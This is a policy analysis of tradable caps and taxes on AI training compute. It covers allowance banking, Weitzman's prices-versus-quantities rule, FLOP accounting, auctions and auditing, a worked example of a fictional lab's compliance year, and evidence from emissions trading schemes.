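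Suppose lab A would normally use 70 units a year under the cap. If it instead uses 50 units a year for three years and banks the other 20 each year, it can train a model with 130 units in the fourth year. That is more than the 100 it would have used in a year with no cap. Its four-year total is still 280 units, but if harm is the square of each year's run, banking raises total harm from 19,600 points to 24,400.

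Technical progress makes saving allowances more tempting, because a banked allowance will be enough to train a more capable model in four years. felipecalerof describes a similar build-up, called an "overhang", in which chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause in training and AI then advances unusually fast when the pause ends. A large bank of allowances could cause a similar jump in capability while the cap was still in force.

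The delay might be useful, because other people can work on safety during the three years of smaller runs, and the big run might then be less dangerous. Banking allowances also makes it harder for a lab to compete for customers now. Banking is most worrying if a lab thinks it is close to a breakthrough and can wait.

A regulator could make allowances expire, reduce their value each year or limit how many a lab may hold. The ceiling on single runs may be the better tool too, because a lab could then use its saved allowances to train more models but not a giant one. Strict expiry would give up an advantage of banking. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest, 2016) found that when governments keep revising their policies, allowances that firms can move between years can work better than a tax. If firms expect a tighter cap, they save allowances and the price rises before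 the new rule arrives. For climate policy, Pizer and Prest valued this advantage at $2 billion over five years, though it can disappear if the revisions reflect political noise more than evidence. AI rules would probably need frequent revision, so the choice between expiry and banking matters more than it would in a settled industry.

### Should the government set the price or the quantity?

Even if compute were perfectly interchangeable, a government could tax it instead of capping it. In the two-lab market, a tax of $30 million per unit has the same effect as a tradable cap of 100 units, so a government with complete information could choose either.

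In practice it has to choose before it knows how much the labs will want. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out in 1974 which mistake is worse. Let *q* be the reduction in compute, *C* what that reduction costs the labs, and *B* the benefit to everyone else. *C″* measures how quickly the cost of each further unit of reduction rises. *B″* does the same for the benefit, and is negative because later reductions help less than earlier ones. Finally, σ² is the variance of the government's error about the labs' marginal cost. The expected advantage of a tax over a fixed quantity is approximately

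Δ = σ²(*B″* + *C″*) / 2(*C″*)²

If Δ is positive, the tax is better, which happens when the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve. A larger σ² increases the magnitude of Δ but doesn't change its sign.

In the two-lab market, *C″* is 0.5, because each unit the labs give up costs them $0.5 million more than the one before. Suppose the government believes the 100th unit of training does $30 million of harm, so a tax of $30 million per unit and a cap of 100 units both look right. Then a new training method makes every unit worth $10 million more to both labs. They expand to 120 units under the tax, while under the cap they stay at 100 and the allowance price rises to $40 million.

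If each extra unit does $2 million more harm than the one before, the ideal total is now 104. The cap is much closer to that than the tax is, and choosing the tax costs the world $300 million more than choosing the cap. If the increase in harm is only $0.1 million per unit, the ideal is about 117 and the tax is better by $80 million. The two policies are equally good when the increase is $0.5 million, the same as *C″*.

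The choice between a cap and a tax depends on how sharply harm rises with compute. Weitzman gives the extreme example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Planners wouldn't just set a price per flight, because too few planes might come and the result would be disastrous. felipecalerof applies the same reasoning to AI, favouring caps for catastrophes that might begin abruptly at some level of capability and taxes for harms that grow smoothly, such as unemployment.

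The argument from catastrophe supports a cap only if the government knows roughly where the danger begins. Suppose a disaster follows if total training passes some threshold, but the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200 units. Each additional unit then adds half a percentage point to the chance of disaster. Expected harm rises in a straight line, so *B″* is zero, and under Weitzman's rule a tax is better than a cap.

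Weitzman also leaned towards quantities because, when the marginal cost curve is nearly flat, a small error in the tax causes a huge change in what firms do. A government that doesn't know the slope of either the marginal cost or the marginal benefit curve may prefer a cap to avoid that risk. This seems relevant to AI, where a new method could quickly make compute far more valuable than expected.

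Taxes do better when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, since each can adjust to its own circumstances. Frontier AI has few developers, and they use similar methods. A discovery that makes compute more valuable to one is likely to make it more valuable to the others soon, so much of this advantage disappears. The similarity also matters when several governments regulate compute. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) shows that governments regulating the same pollutant can each apply the original rule separately, but the proof assumes that their uncertainties are independent.

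### Tax, tradable cap, fixed quotas or licences

Weitzman compares a tax with fixed quotas and mentions trading only in passing. Williams adds a tradable cap as a third option. Which is best depends on whether a reduction at one lab can substitute for a reduction at another. If harm depends only on the labs' total compute, the substitution is perfect and a tradable cap always beats fixed quotas. If the harm from each lab's training doesn't depend on what the others do, a tradable cap is never the best of the three, provided the government sets each policy as well as its information allows. In that case, fixed quotas are best if harm rises steeply with compute, and a tax is best if it rises gently.

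The squared-harm example belongs to the second group because A's run does the same damage whatever B does. It is therefore an argument against tradable allowances altogether, as well as for adjusting them.

A *tax* suits gradual harms and governments that fear crushing the industry more than missing a target. It raises money and lets labs pay to train more as AI becomes more profitable, rather than holding them to a fixed limit. felipecalerof considers this an advantage because less pressure builds up, but admits that it weakens the restraint on training. If harm varies between labs, the tax can vary too, and Fowlie and Muller found that adjusting a price for damage worked better than adjusting allowances. The government would still need to estimate the risk, but a mistake would not change other firms' permit prices.

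A tradable cap makes sense only if the total compute used by all labs matters. The best reason to think it does is that discoveries spread. Labs publish research, hire each other's staff and copy what works, so an experiment at one lab can speed up another. felipecalerof concedes that limits on individual companies might not slow the field for this reason, and that a limit on the whole field might be necessary. This makes the comparison with carbon much closer, since knowledge from many labs goes into something like a common stock. Trading would also mean the regulator doesn't have to guess which lab has the best use for each unit. However, this argument supports capping research compute in general, and it gives little reason to leave the largest runs unrestricted.

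*Fixed quotas*, which labs cannot sell, make more sense when the danger comes from one company getting too far ahead or training too large a model. In the example, they leave the labs $400 million worse off than trading would, but they keep A at 50 units. felipecalerof would raise a company's limit if it made a convincing safety case, which rewards caution without letting the company buy a higher limit. The regulator would have to stop firms from splitting in two to collect a second quota. It would also have to decide what quota to give newcomers, who could simply buy allowances in a market.

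*Licensing* doesn't need a common unit of harm. A regulator would examine a proposed run, or the model it produced, and approve it only if the safeguards were good enough. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models for scrutiny, then rely mainly on what the models can do. Weitzman noted that prices are at a disadvantage when an activity is hard to measure on a continuous scale but easy to test against a standard. Dangerous capabilities might fit that description better than compute does. But it would be hard to agree on the standard, because experts disagree about what AI might do and what would count as adequate protection. Licensing also wouldn't limit the number of runs that looked safe, so it wouldn't slow the field if every lab passed.

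A government could combine these policies: it could license the most dangerous runs, limit their size, and let labs trade allowances for the rest of their training. The allowances would then cover the training where one lab's compute can most nearly substitute for another's. Someone who retired allowances could reasonably hope to slow research across the field, but would have to rely on the size limit and the licences to stop any particular model.

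## How would an allowance be defined, issued and checked?

A government would need a long set of rules before it could auction allowances for training compute. No published proposal contains one, though many of the rules could come from carbon markets and existing AI laws. The details matter because labs would change their behavior in response to them.

### Operations or chip-hours

An allowance could cover a number of operations or a number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Christoph points out that chip-hours are easier to count because cloud companies already track them for billing. But chips keep getting faster. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second, about three times as many as the older A100. Under a cap on chip-hours, labs could roughly triple their training compute by replacing A100s with H100s.

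A cap in FLOP avoids this, but FLOP are harder to measure. The calculation from hardware records needs the chips' running time, their top speed and their utilisation, the share of that speed they actually reached. One of the European Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At 50% utilisation, that comes to

370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

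The chip-hours appear on an invoice and the chip's top speed on a data sheet, but the top speed depends on which circuits are counted. Bornstein and Bedi put the H100's at 133.8 trillion operations per second, which is the speed of its general-purpose circuits rather than the faster ones built for AI. A developer allowed to use the lower figure could cut its reported compute by 86%, so the regulator should publish one rating for each chip.

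Utilisation is the hardest part to verify, since it comes from the developer's own software. A regulator could prevent labs from misreporting it by requiring allowances for every chip-hour as if the chip had run at full speed. A lab at 40% utilisation would then need as many allowances as a lab at 50% for the same chip-hours, despite doing a fifth less work. Actual training would also grow under an unchanged cap as labs learned to keep their chips busier.

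AI chips can also do more operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If allowances were scarce, equal counting would push labs back towards 16-bit numbers, because they would want to get the most out of each operation even if training then took more chips and electricity. If 8-bit operations each counted as half an operation, labs would favour them and get more training out of the same cap. A regulator could look for a fair weight by training the same small model in several formats, but it would have to keep revising that weight while labs lobbied over it, so equal counting seems the better place to start.

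Whatever the unit, a market needs more accurate figures than current law requires. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%, which is enough to tell whether a model is far above a threshold. But if a cap allowed the same margin and every lab reported the lowest figure it could, actual training compute could exceed the cap by 30% without anyone breaking the rules.

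### Which training counts

The narrowest option is to count only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler recommend for thresholds. Fine-tuning usually adds little compute, though they mention a case where it added about 14%. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise a model's abilities as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Under a cap on pretraining alone, a lab would put as much effort as it could into the later stages that aren't counted.

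Experiments are a bigger omission. If felipecalerof's figure of 10% for final runs is typical, a cap on those runs would miss nine-tenths of research compute. But that figure covers one lab in one year, and labs rarely publish a breakdown. The share could easily be different at a lab that runs fewer experiments, or in a year with an unusually large final run. If it were 30%, the cap would cover three times as much of the lab's research compute. A regulator would be wise to collect at least a year of compulsory reports before choosing a number.

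A cap's rules would also have to settle whether to count other compute that the Commission excludes. Besides evaluations and exploratory research, the Commission leaves out auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning, and failed experiments in making synthetic data. In distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another, the compute used for the original model doesn't count towards the imitator.

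These exclusions make more sense for a threshold, which applies to one model at a time, than for a cap. So does the Commission's rule for merged models. When a developer merges two models, the compute used for both counts towards the new one, even if the developer has already reported it for the old ones. Under a cap, this rule would make the developer surrender allowances twice for the same compute. A surrender obligation should therefore depend on the operations a company performed during the year rather than on each model's running total.

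The simplest broad rule would count all computation on a developer's chips except documented service to customers and safety evaluations. Failed runs, reward models and experiments would all need allowances. The regulator wouldn't have to decide whether an experiment had contributed to a model or only taught the staff something, a distinction that gets harder to draw when AI agents run the experiments. But labs would have a reason to report training as service to customers, so the regulator would have to concentrate its checks there. It would also have to decide whether to exempt safety research that involves training models. An exemption would help useful work, but labs would label as much of their research as they could "safety research".

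### Who owes the allowances

A regulator could impose the obligation on chip makers, data centres or developers. Chip makers are the smallest group, and Plan A's permits apply at the chip-making stage. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats those permits as a kind of tax on capital and argues that companies would find them harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because companies must pay before the hardware exists.

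Like Plan A, such a cap has the drawback of limiting all computing rather than just training. It also does not restrict chips already in use.

Data centre operators know how many chips each customer used and for how long, but often not why. Developers know what they used the chips for, but have the strongest motive to misreport it. It would therefore be sensible for developers to surrender the allowances and for data centre operators to report each customer's chip-hours separately, much as employers report wages that their workers also declare. A company that trains in its own data centres would need closer auditing, because both reports would come from the same company.

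The scheme would also need a definition of a data centre. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* offers a strict one, drafted for a halt to AI development, which covers any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection, or work on a task together. At half speed, 16 H100s perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations a year, which is one four-hundredth of the threshold in California's AI law. A rule this strict would make it hard to split a training run across small sites, but it would also affect many universities and ordinary companies. The rules could require small sites to register and report, and require only large developers to surrender allowances.

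### Thresholds and split runs

Suppose one allowance covers 10²⁴ FLOP and the scheme applies to runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need 101 allowances, while a run of 0.99 × 10²⁶ would need none, so many developers would stop just short of the threshold. Requiring allowances only for compute above the threshold would remove this jump, but the first 10²⁶ FLOP of every run would then be exempt, and labs would do more, smaller runs. It would be better to apply the threshold to a company's total training compute in a year and, once the company passed it, to require allowances for the whole total. Each company would then face one jump a year instead of one per run, and few frontier labs could stay below the threshold.

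The regulator would then have to stop companies from splitting up their compute among affiliates. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a safety disclosure law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define affiliates as companies under common control. They use the definition only to decide whether a group's revenue exceeds $500 million, but it would work equally well for adding up a group's compute. It would miss two independent labs that each did half of a training run. New York's definition of a "person" might cover them, since it includes a group of people or companies acting together.

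Splitting one run into stages is easier to deal with. The European Commission includes the compute behind any existing model that a developer builds on, so if a second run continues the first, the first run's compute counts toward the second's total. An annual company total would also include both stages if the same company ran them. If different companies ran them, each would need allowances for its own part, if that part was large enough for the scheme to cover.

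EU law is more lenient towards companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Three companies could each add 30%, nearly doubling the total, without any of them becoming a provider. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have set a threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California Assembly analysis. It would have covered new models only if they cost more than $100 million to train at market prices. A dollar threshold would be a poor fit for a cap, because the same money buys more compute each year.

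### Past use, benchmarks or auctions

Giving allowances to companies according to their past use is called grandfathering. Bornstein and Bedi write it as

A = γ × H

H is the company's past use and γ is a number below 1 that shrinks the allocation. A company's incentive to limit its use depends on whether the regulator updates H. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an allowance for one unit costs $30 million. If this year's use determines next year's allocation, a company that trains with one more unit gives up $30 million now but receives allowances worth $27 million next year, so the unit costs it only about $3 million. The cap still limits total use, so the companies' extra demand would raise the allowance price instead of the total.

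A fixed baseline from before the scheme avoids this, unless labs expect the scheme and train as much as they can during the baseline year. It also gives newcomers no free allowances, so they would have to buy all of theirs on the market, while established labs would get most of theirs free.

Allocating allowances by benchmark requires a measure of output, such as tonnes of steel. Bornstein and Bedi report that California has set benchmarks at 90% of average emissions per unit of output, and the EU at the level of the best 10% of producers. AI training has no obvious equivalent measure. If labs earned allowances for high test scores, the scheme would reward the progress it was meant to slow. If they earned allowances for each model released, they would release more models. Allocating allowances by revenue would favour the labs that already had the most customers.

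Auctions need no baseline or measure of output, and a new lab can bid on the same terms as an established one. The main difficulty is the small number of bidders. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects frontier regulation to focus on five to ten companies. A group that small could agree to bid low, and a rich lab could buy more than it needed to hold back a rival. Sealed bids and several small auctions a year would make both tactics harder without ruling them out. Even so, auctions look like the best of the three for training, perhaps with some free allowances in the early years to reduce the initial cost.

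### Expiry, price limits and the size of the cap

Belfield notes that the most capable models take months to train, so allowances that expired every December would needlessly interrupt runs. A two-year life would let a lab finish its run but prevent it from saving allowances for four years to train a giant model.

A holding limit would restrict how many allowances one company and its affiliates could own at a time. This would make it harder to corner the market, but a low limit would turn the market into a system of quotas. If nobody in the two-lab market could hold more than 40 of the 100 allowances, lab A could not hold the 70 it would otherwise buy.

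Price limits protect labs from very high prices and the scheme from very low ones, but they make the cap flexible. In the two-lab market, a new training method pushed the price from $30 million to $40 million. If the regulator had promised to sell extra allowances at $35 million, the labs would have bought another 10 and trained with 110 units. If every unit had instead become worth $20 million less, the price would have fallen to $10 million. But if the regulator had refused to sell below $20 million, the labs would have used only 80 units, and 20 allowances would have gone unsold. These limits also affect what happens when somebody retires an allowance.

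The cap would need a schedule. The EU's carbon cap falls every year, but a compute cap could rise every year and still be strict. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that the compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If demand kept growing at that rate and the cap doubled each year, after three years demand would be 64 times its original level and the cap only eight times.

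*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls for a way to update any threshold, and Heim and Koessler give reasons to move one in either direction. Better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous, which favours a lower threshold, while evidence that large models pose little risk favours a higher one. A regulator setting a cap would face the same arguments, with billions of dollars depending on the result. It could fix the cap for the next three years and revise only the caps for later years. Labs could then plan their training runs, but the regulator would be slow to respond to a surprise.

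### What the law already counts

None of this exists for compute, but three major laws already require developers to work out how much they used for training.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Training after pretraining | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Must developers report the amount? | Yes, as an estimate | No | Not by default |
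| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's duties for models above its threshold have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 to delay many of its other rules, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the timetable for general-purpose models did not change.

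New York's governor signed a rewritten RAISE Act in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the act as close to California's law. Both states require developers to publish reports about their models and report serious safety incidents to the authorities. The published reports cover matters such as release dates, intended uses and catastrophic risks, but don't have to include the amount of compute used. Large developers in New York must also file a statement listing their owners and contacts. The state can require other information in that statement, so it may be able to ask for a compute figure without a new law.

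For now, the calculation may stay in a company's files. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memo recording their computing assumptions and explaining whether the law covers their company.

To turn these thresholds into a market, a legislature would have to require developers to report their total training compute each year, including runs for models below the thresholds. The obligation would have to begin at training rather than release. California and New York require a report when a developer releases a model, so a lab could train one for internal use and publish nothing about it. The regulator would also need accounts to record who owned which allowances, outside verifiers, a surrender date and, most importantly, a different kind of penalty.

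New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If an allowance cost $500,000, a lab that was 100 short would save $50 million by not buying them, far more than either fine. The AI Act's maximum is higher, at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. But it also doesn't depend on how many units the developer hid, and paying it wouldn't oblige the developer to make up the shortfall. Like the carbon market, a compute scheme would need to charge for each missing allowance and add the shortfall to what the developer owes the next year.

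### Checking the numbers

A verifier would naturally start with the developer's own records, which show each model's size, how much data it processed and which chips were used. Developers already keep these records to manage their training runs, and the European Commission expects them to document how they estimated their compute. The verifier could compare the compute estimated from model size and data with the compute estimated from chip-hours, and investigate any gap.

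Some gaps would have innocent explanations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them later. If they recompute all of them, the extra forward pass raises training from about 6 operations per parameter per token to about 8. The Commission leaves this extra work out of the total, but the chips still do it and the data centre still bills for it, so the regulator would need a standard correction.

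Cloud bills are the best independent check available today. Heim and Koessler argue that compute providers can confirm how much a customer used without revealing secrets about the model. Regulators don't routinely receive these billing records. Belfield's proposals built on a 2023 US executive order that would have required companies to report large training runs and data centres, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

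A bill doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know that the chips exist. Belfield therefore proposes a register that would give every advanced chip a unique identity and track its owner, with random inspections. Neither the AI Act nor the two state laws creates such a register. Belfield also describes a remote check in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a random chip. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else.

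Sampling could be very effective. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 registered chips, and 1,000 that should be idle are secretly training a model. If the auditor tests 300 chips at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 1,000 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the puzzle shows only whether a chip is busy, not whether it is training a model or serving customers, and the auditor can't test a chip that is missing from the register. Detecting unreported or foreign training would need other methods.

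Outside audits have begun to appear in AI law, though they don't yet check compute. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that an Illinois law taking effect at the start of 2027 requires independent audits of developers' compliance with safety rules. The auditors might also be able to verify compute reports if they hired people who could read training logs.

With random audits like Christoph's, penalties have to be higher because some cheats escape. If an allowance costs $500,000 and a lab has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $5 million per hidden unit of compute, or cheating pays on average. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, so the regulator could check all of them every year, as the EU does with thousands of factories. Random checks would be more useful for individual chips and smaller companies.

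Christoph compares metering compute to measuring carbon emissions at the smokestack. The US Acid Rain Program shows how thorough smokestack measurement can be. Coal plants have instruments in their chimneys that measure sulphur dioxide and gas flow, and the plants send hourly figures to the EPA every quarter. When an instrument fails, the plant must fill the gap with an estimate. The more often its instruments are down, the less favourable the estimate, so the owner has a reason to keep them working.

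AI has no equivalent of the chimney monitor, which can measure a power plant's emissions without anyone needing to know why the plant burned the coal. A meter on a chip could count operations continuously, but whether the developer owes an allowance depends on what the operations were for, and somebody has to look at the developer's software to find out. Compute accounting is closer to how most factories in the EU's carbon market calculate their emissions, which is to multiply the fuel they burned by its carbon content.

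The rule for missing data would transfer well, however. If a developer couldn't document what a chip was doing during certain hours, the regulator could count those hours as training at full speed. Developers would have a strong reason to keep complete logs, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove what happened during the gaps.

### One developer's year

Fernhill is an imaginary developer that rents 25,000 H100s. Its government has adopted the broad rule, so Fernhill needs allowances for all computing except customer service and safety evaluations. Each allowance covers 10²⁴ FLOP, and the scheme uses the same calendar as the EU's carbon market.

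In January, the regulator gives Fernhill 120 free allowances, which is 60% of the 200 units it used in a fixed baseline year. Fernhill also has 10 left over from last year. It buys another 140 for $500,000 each at the year's four auctions, which brings its holdings to 270 and costs $70 million.

By December, its own records show the following:

| Work | Calculation | Allowances needed |
|---|---|---|
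| Pretraining the model it releases | 6 × 300 billion parameters × 20 trillion tokens | 36 |
| A pretraining run that failed halfway | 6 × 300 billion × 10 trillion | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 × 300 billion × 10 trillion | 30 |
| Synthetic data, mostly discarded | 2 × 300 billion × 10 trillion | 6 |
| Experiments | Chip-hours | 202 |
| Total | | 292 |

If the scheme covered only the pretraining of released models, Fernhill would need 36 allowances. Under the Commission's current counting rules, it would need about 72, because the failed run and the experiments would not count. Under the broad rule, it is 22 allowances short, so it buys them from a rival at $600,000 each, for a total of $13.2 million.

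In February, an outside verifier compares Fernhill's records with the data centre's bill. The chips ran all year, for 219 million chip-hours. Fernhill attributes 55 million of those to customers and safety evaluations, leaving 164 million for training. At 50% utilisation, that matches the 292 units Fernhill calculated. But the job logs show that 4.5 million of the supposed customer hours went on experiments, which adds 8 units. Fernhill corrects the total to 300 and files its report by 31 March.

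Fernhill could surrender its 292 allowances and pay the penalty, which this government has set at $1.5 million for each missing allowance. That would cost $12 million, and Fernhill would still owe the 8 allowances next year. Instead it buys 8 more over the summer at $700,000 each, for $5.6 million, which brings its spending on allowances for the year to $88.8 million. If its chips rent for $2 an hour, its training hours cost $337 million, and the allowances add about 26% to that. On 30 September, Fernhill surrenders all 300 allowances and the regulator cancels them.

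## What did emissions trading achieve, and what went wrong?

Firms in emissions markets have usually handed in enough allowances to cover their emissions. Almost every power plant in the US sulphur dioxide market did so, as did nearly every factory in a recent Indian trial. The markets' effect on pollution is harder to measure, because emissions also fall when fuel prices change, factories close or governments pass other laws.

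### How much of the fall did the markets cause?

The US sulphur dioxide market opened in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest coal-fired generating units and expanded to about 3,200 units in 2000. From then on, its cap was 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level of emissions. Power plants' emissions fell 36%, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal (Schmalensee and Stavins, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, 2012). By 2010 emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons.

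Railway deregulation caused some of the fall in emissions. Congress freed railways to set their own rates in 1976 and 1980, and the price of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Some plants switched to this coal simply because it was cheap, so emissions were already falling before the market opened. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early cuts to the railways and two-thirds to the market.

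The fall in EU emissions also has mixed causes. The European Commission reports that emissions under the EU ETS have halved since 2005 and fell 1.3% in 2025. Industrial emissions fell 3.3% that year, according to SteelOrbis's *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions* (2026). Not all of that industrial drop can be credited to the carbon market, because the Commission linked part of it to a slowdown in construction and other parts of the economy, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises* (2026).

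*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) pooled 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and trading schemes. Each evaluation estimates what emissions would have been without the carbon price, often by looking at similar firms or regions that didn't pay one. On average, carbon pricing lowered emissions by 10.4%. That figure may be too high, because journals tend to prefer striking results. Among the estimates with enough statistical power, the average was 6.8%.

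The table gives the uncorrected estimates for four schemes. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is a market for carbon dioxide allowances for power plants in the northeastern US.

| Scheme | Articles or studies | Average price per tonne (2010 dollars) | Estimated change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese regional pilots | 35 | Under $8 | −13.1% |
| EU ETS | 13 | $20 | −7.3% |
| British Columbia carbon tax | 7 | $18 | −5.4% |
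| RGGI | 5 | $3 | −21% |

Emissions have fallen by 50% since 2005. If the EU scheme still lowers them by 7.3%, they would have fallen by about 46% without it. The scheme's effect is probably larger now, because allowances cost much more than in most of the years studied and evaluations covering longer periods tend to find bigger effects.

RGGI's estimated 21% emissions reduction looks too large to come from a $3 carbon price alone. The scheme started at about the same time as the shale gas boom, which made gas cheap enough to displace coal. Participating states cut emissions more than other states, so RGGI may have had some effect, but the estimate shrinks after correction for publication bias. Caiazza, in *Climate Blob NGO Tries and Spectacularly Fails to Defend RGGI*, credits only 7.6% of the observed reductions to projects funded by RGGI's revenue and concludes that the rest would have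 happened anyway. That conclusion is too strong because it ignores any effect of the carbon price itself on which plants ran. Still, Caiazza reports that emissions in the region are now 6% higher than seven years ago, and Canary Media's *Is it time to rethink the Northeast's cap-and-trade system?* also finds that RGGI is cutting emissions less than it used to.

*Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?* (Green, 2021) reviewed 37 studies and was more pessimistic, concluding that carbon pricing generally cuts emissions by 0–2% a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues object that Green had no formal method for combining the results. The two reviews may be closer than they look, since a 1% cut every year adds up to almost 7% after seven years.

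### A randomised trial in Surat

The best evidence comes from a trial in Surat, an Indian industrial city of 7 million people, described in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025). The researchers helped the state regulator set up a market for particulates, the fine dust and soot from factory chimneys. The trial randomly assigned 162 coal-burning plants to the market and left 156 under the existing limits on how dirty their smoke could be. Fuel prices, the economy and the pandemic affected both groups alike.

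The plants in the market emitted 20–30% less than the others, depending on how gaps in the monitoring data were filled. Both groups had to install continuous monitors, but in an earlier trial the monitors alone had made no difference to emissions.

Only 66% of the plants assigned to the market had met the old limits, but once in the market they held enough allowances 99% of the time. Each plant had to leave a deposit with the regulator, which deducted a fine of twice the maximum allowance price for every missing allowance. In the first period, one plant fell short and hadn't paid its deposit, so the regulator shut it for two weeks. It reopened after paying a penalty of more than ten times what the missing allowances would have cost.

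The trial therefore tested trading together with automatic fines and a cap that turned out stricter than the old limits, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. But it does show that a regulator with a weak enforcement record can run such a market, which is encouraging for a compute scheme that would have to start from nothing. *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat is now setting up a second particulate market in Ahmedabad. It also quotes Karthik Ganesan, a researcher at a New Delhi think tank, who thinks it may take years for cap-and-trade to make an appreciable difference in India.

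### Did trading make the cuts cheaper?

In Surat, trading lowered the running costs of pollution control by an estimated 11% for the same emissions. Greenstone and colleagues based this estimate on the plants' 8,433 bids to buy or sell allowances. A plant that bids 10 rupees for the right to emit another kilogram presumably expects to spend about 10 rupees to avoid emitting it. The team used the bids to estimate each plant's costs, then compared how emissions cuts were divided among plants in the market and among plants outside it.

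Estimates of the savings from the sulphur dioxide market run from 15% to 90%, partly because researchers compare the market with different hypothetical regulations. The estimated savings are high when the alternative is a rule requiring every plant to install a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the smoke, because plants would have lost the option of burning cheap low-sulphur coal instead. An earlier US scheme for phasing lead out of petrol saved refineries about 20%, according to Schwartz.

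Savings of 10–20% would be worth having in a compute market too, unless trading moved compute to a much more dangerous lab.

### Setting a cap without good data

The EU set its cap for 2005–07 before anyone had verified the factories' emissions. Governments issued more allowances than firms needed, and in 2007 the price fell almost to zero because firms couldn't carry the surplus into the next trading period. Christoph recalls that critics declared the scheme a failure, but regulators later tightened the cap.

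Surat's regulator made a similar mistake. It set the first cap at 280 tons a month by assuming every plant would run at full capacity and pollute as much as the old rules allowed. The new monitors showed the cap was too generous, and by the fourth trading period the regulator had cut it to 170 tons. The correction was quick because trading periods lasted only four to six weeks and unused allowances expired at the end of each one.

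RGGI started with 188 million allowances in 2009, and the price was mostly below $2 from that September until March 2013 (Fitch 2026, *If You Needed An Example of How RGGI Raises Electricity Costs*). By 2025 the states had cut the cap to 66.5 million.

Surpluses can last a long time when allowances don't expire. The EU has cancelled more than three billion allowances since 2023 (Kefeli, 2026, *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*). Firms still had a surplus of 1.02 billion in 2025, according to the official count reported in *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (The Brussels Times, 2026). That is about ten months' worth of the 2026 cap for power stations and factories.

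This problem would be easier to solve for compute, because a regulator could collect a year of data from five to ten developers far more quickly than the EU could from thousands of factories. Rapid growth would also correct a cap that was set too high. If demand grows fourfold a year, a cap set at twice current demand starts to bind after six months. Labs could bank spare allowances in the meantime, but only about seven weeks' worth.

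With the same growth, a compute cap would soon require far deeper cuts than these carbon markets have produced. If the cap doubled each year while demand quadrupled, after three years labs would be using 87.5% less compute than they wanted. The significant reductions in the carbon meta-analysis range from 5% to 21%. US power plants cut their sulphur emissions by about two-thirds, but they took 20 years and could buy scrubbers or cleaner coal. Past emissions trading therefore provides little evidence of how high compute prices would go, or of whether governments would keep to the cap once prices rose.

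Chile's particulate market, the only earlier one Greenstone and colleagues know of, had a different measurement problem. Regulators couldn't measure the smoke, so they required allowances for the size of a plant's boiler. A plant that fitted a filter or switched to a cleaner fuel needed just as many allowances as before. The market eventually disbanded after many plants switched to natural gas. FLOP are easier to count than smoke was in Chile, but they are also a proxy for risk. Unless the scheme has something like Christoph's risk multiplier, a lab that improves its safeguards will need as many allowances as one that doesn't.

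### Free allowances and auctions

Free allocation leaves newcomers dependent on established rivals, who may refuse to sell. Schwartz gives the example of airport landing slots, which new airlines accuse the big airlines of hoarding. When Delta and US Airways wanted to swap slots in 2011, the US aviation regulator made them give some up for auction to small and new airlines.

The EU is replacing free allowances for steel, cement and several other products with a carbon charge on imports, and plans to finish by 2034, according to Industriemagazin's *EU-Emissionshandel* (2026). Surat gave away 80% of its allowances, but in proportion to boiler capacity it had measured before the market opened, so a plant couldn't earn more by polluting more.

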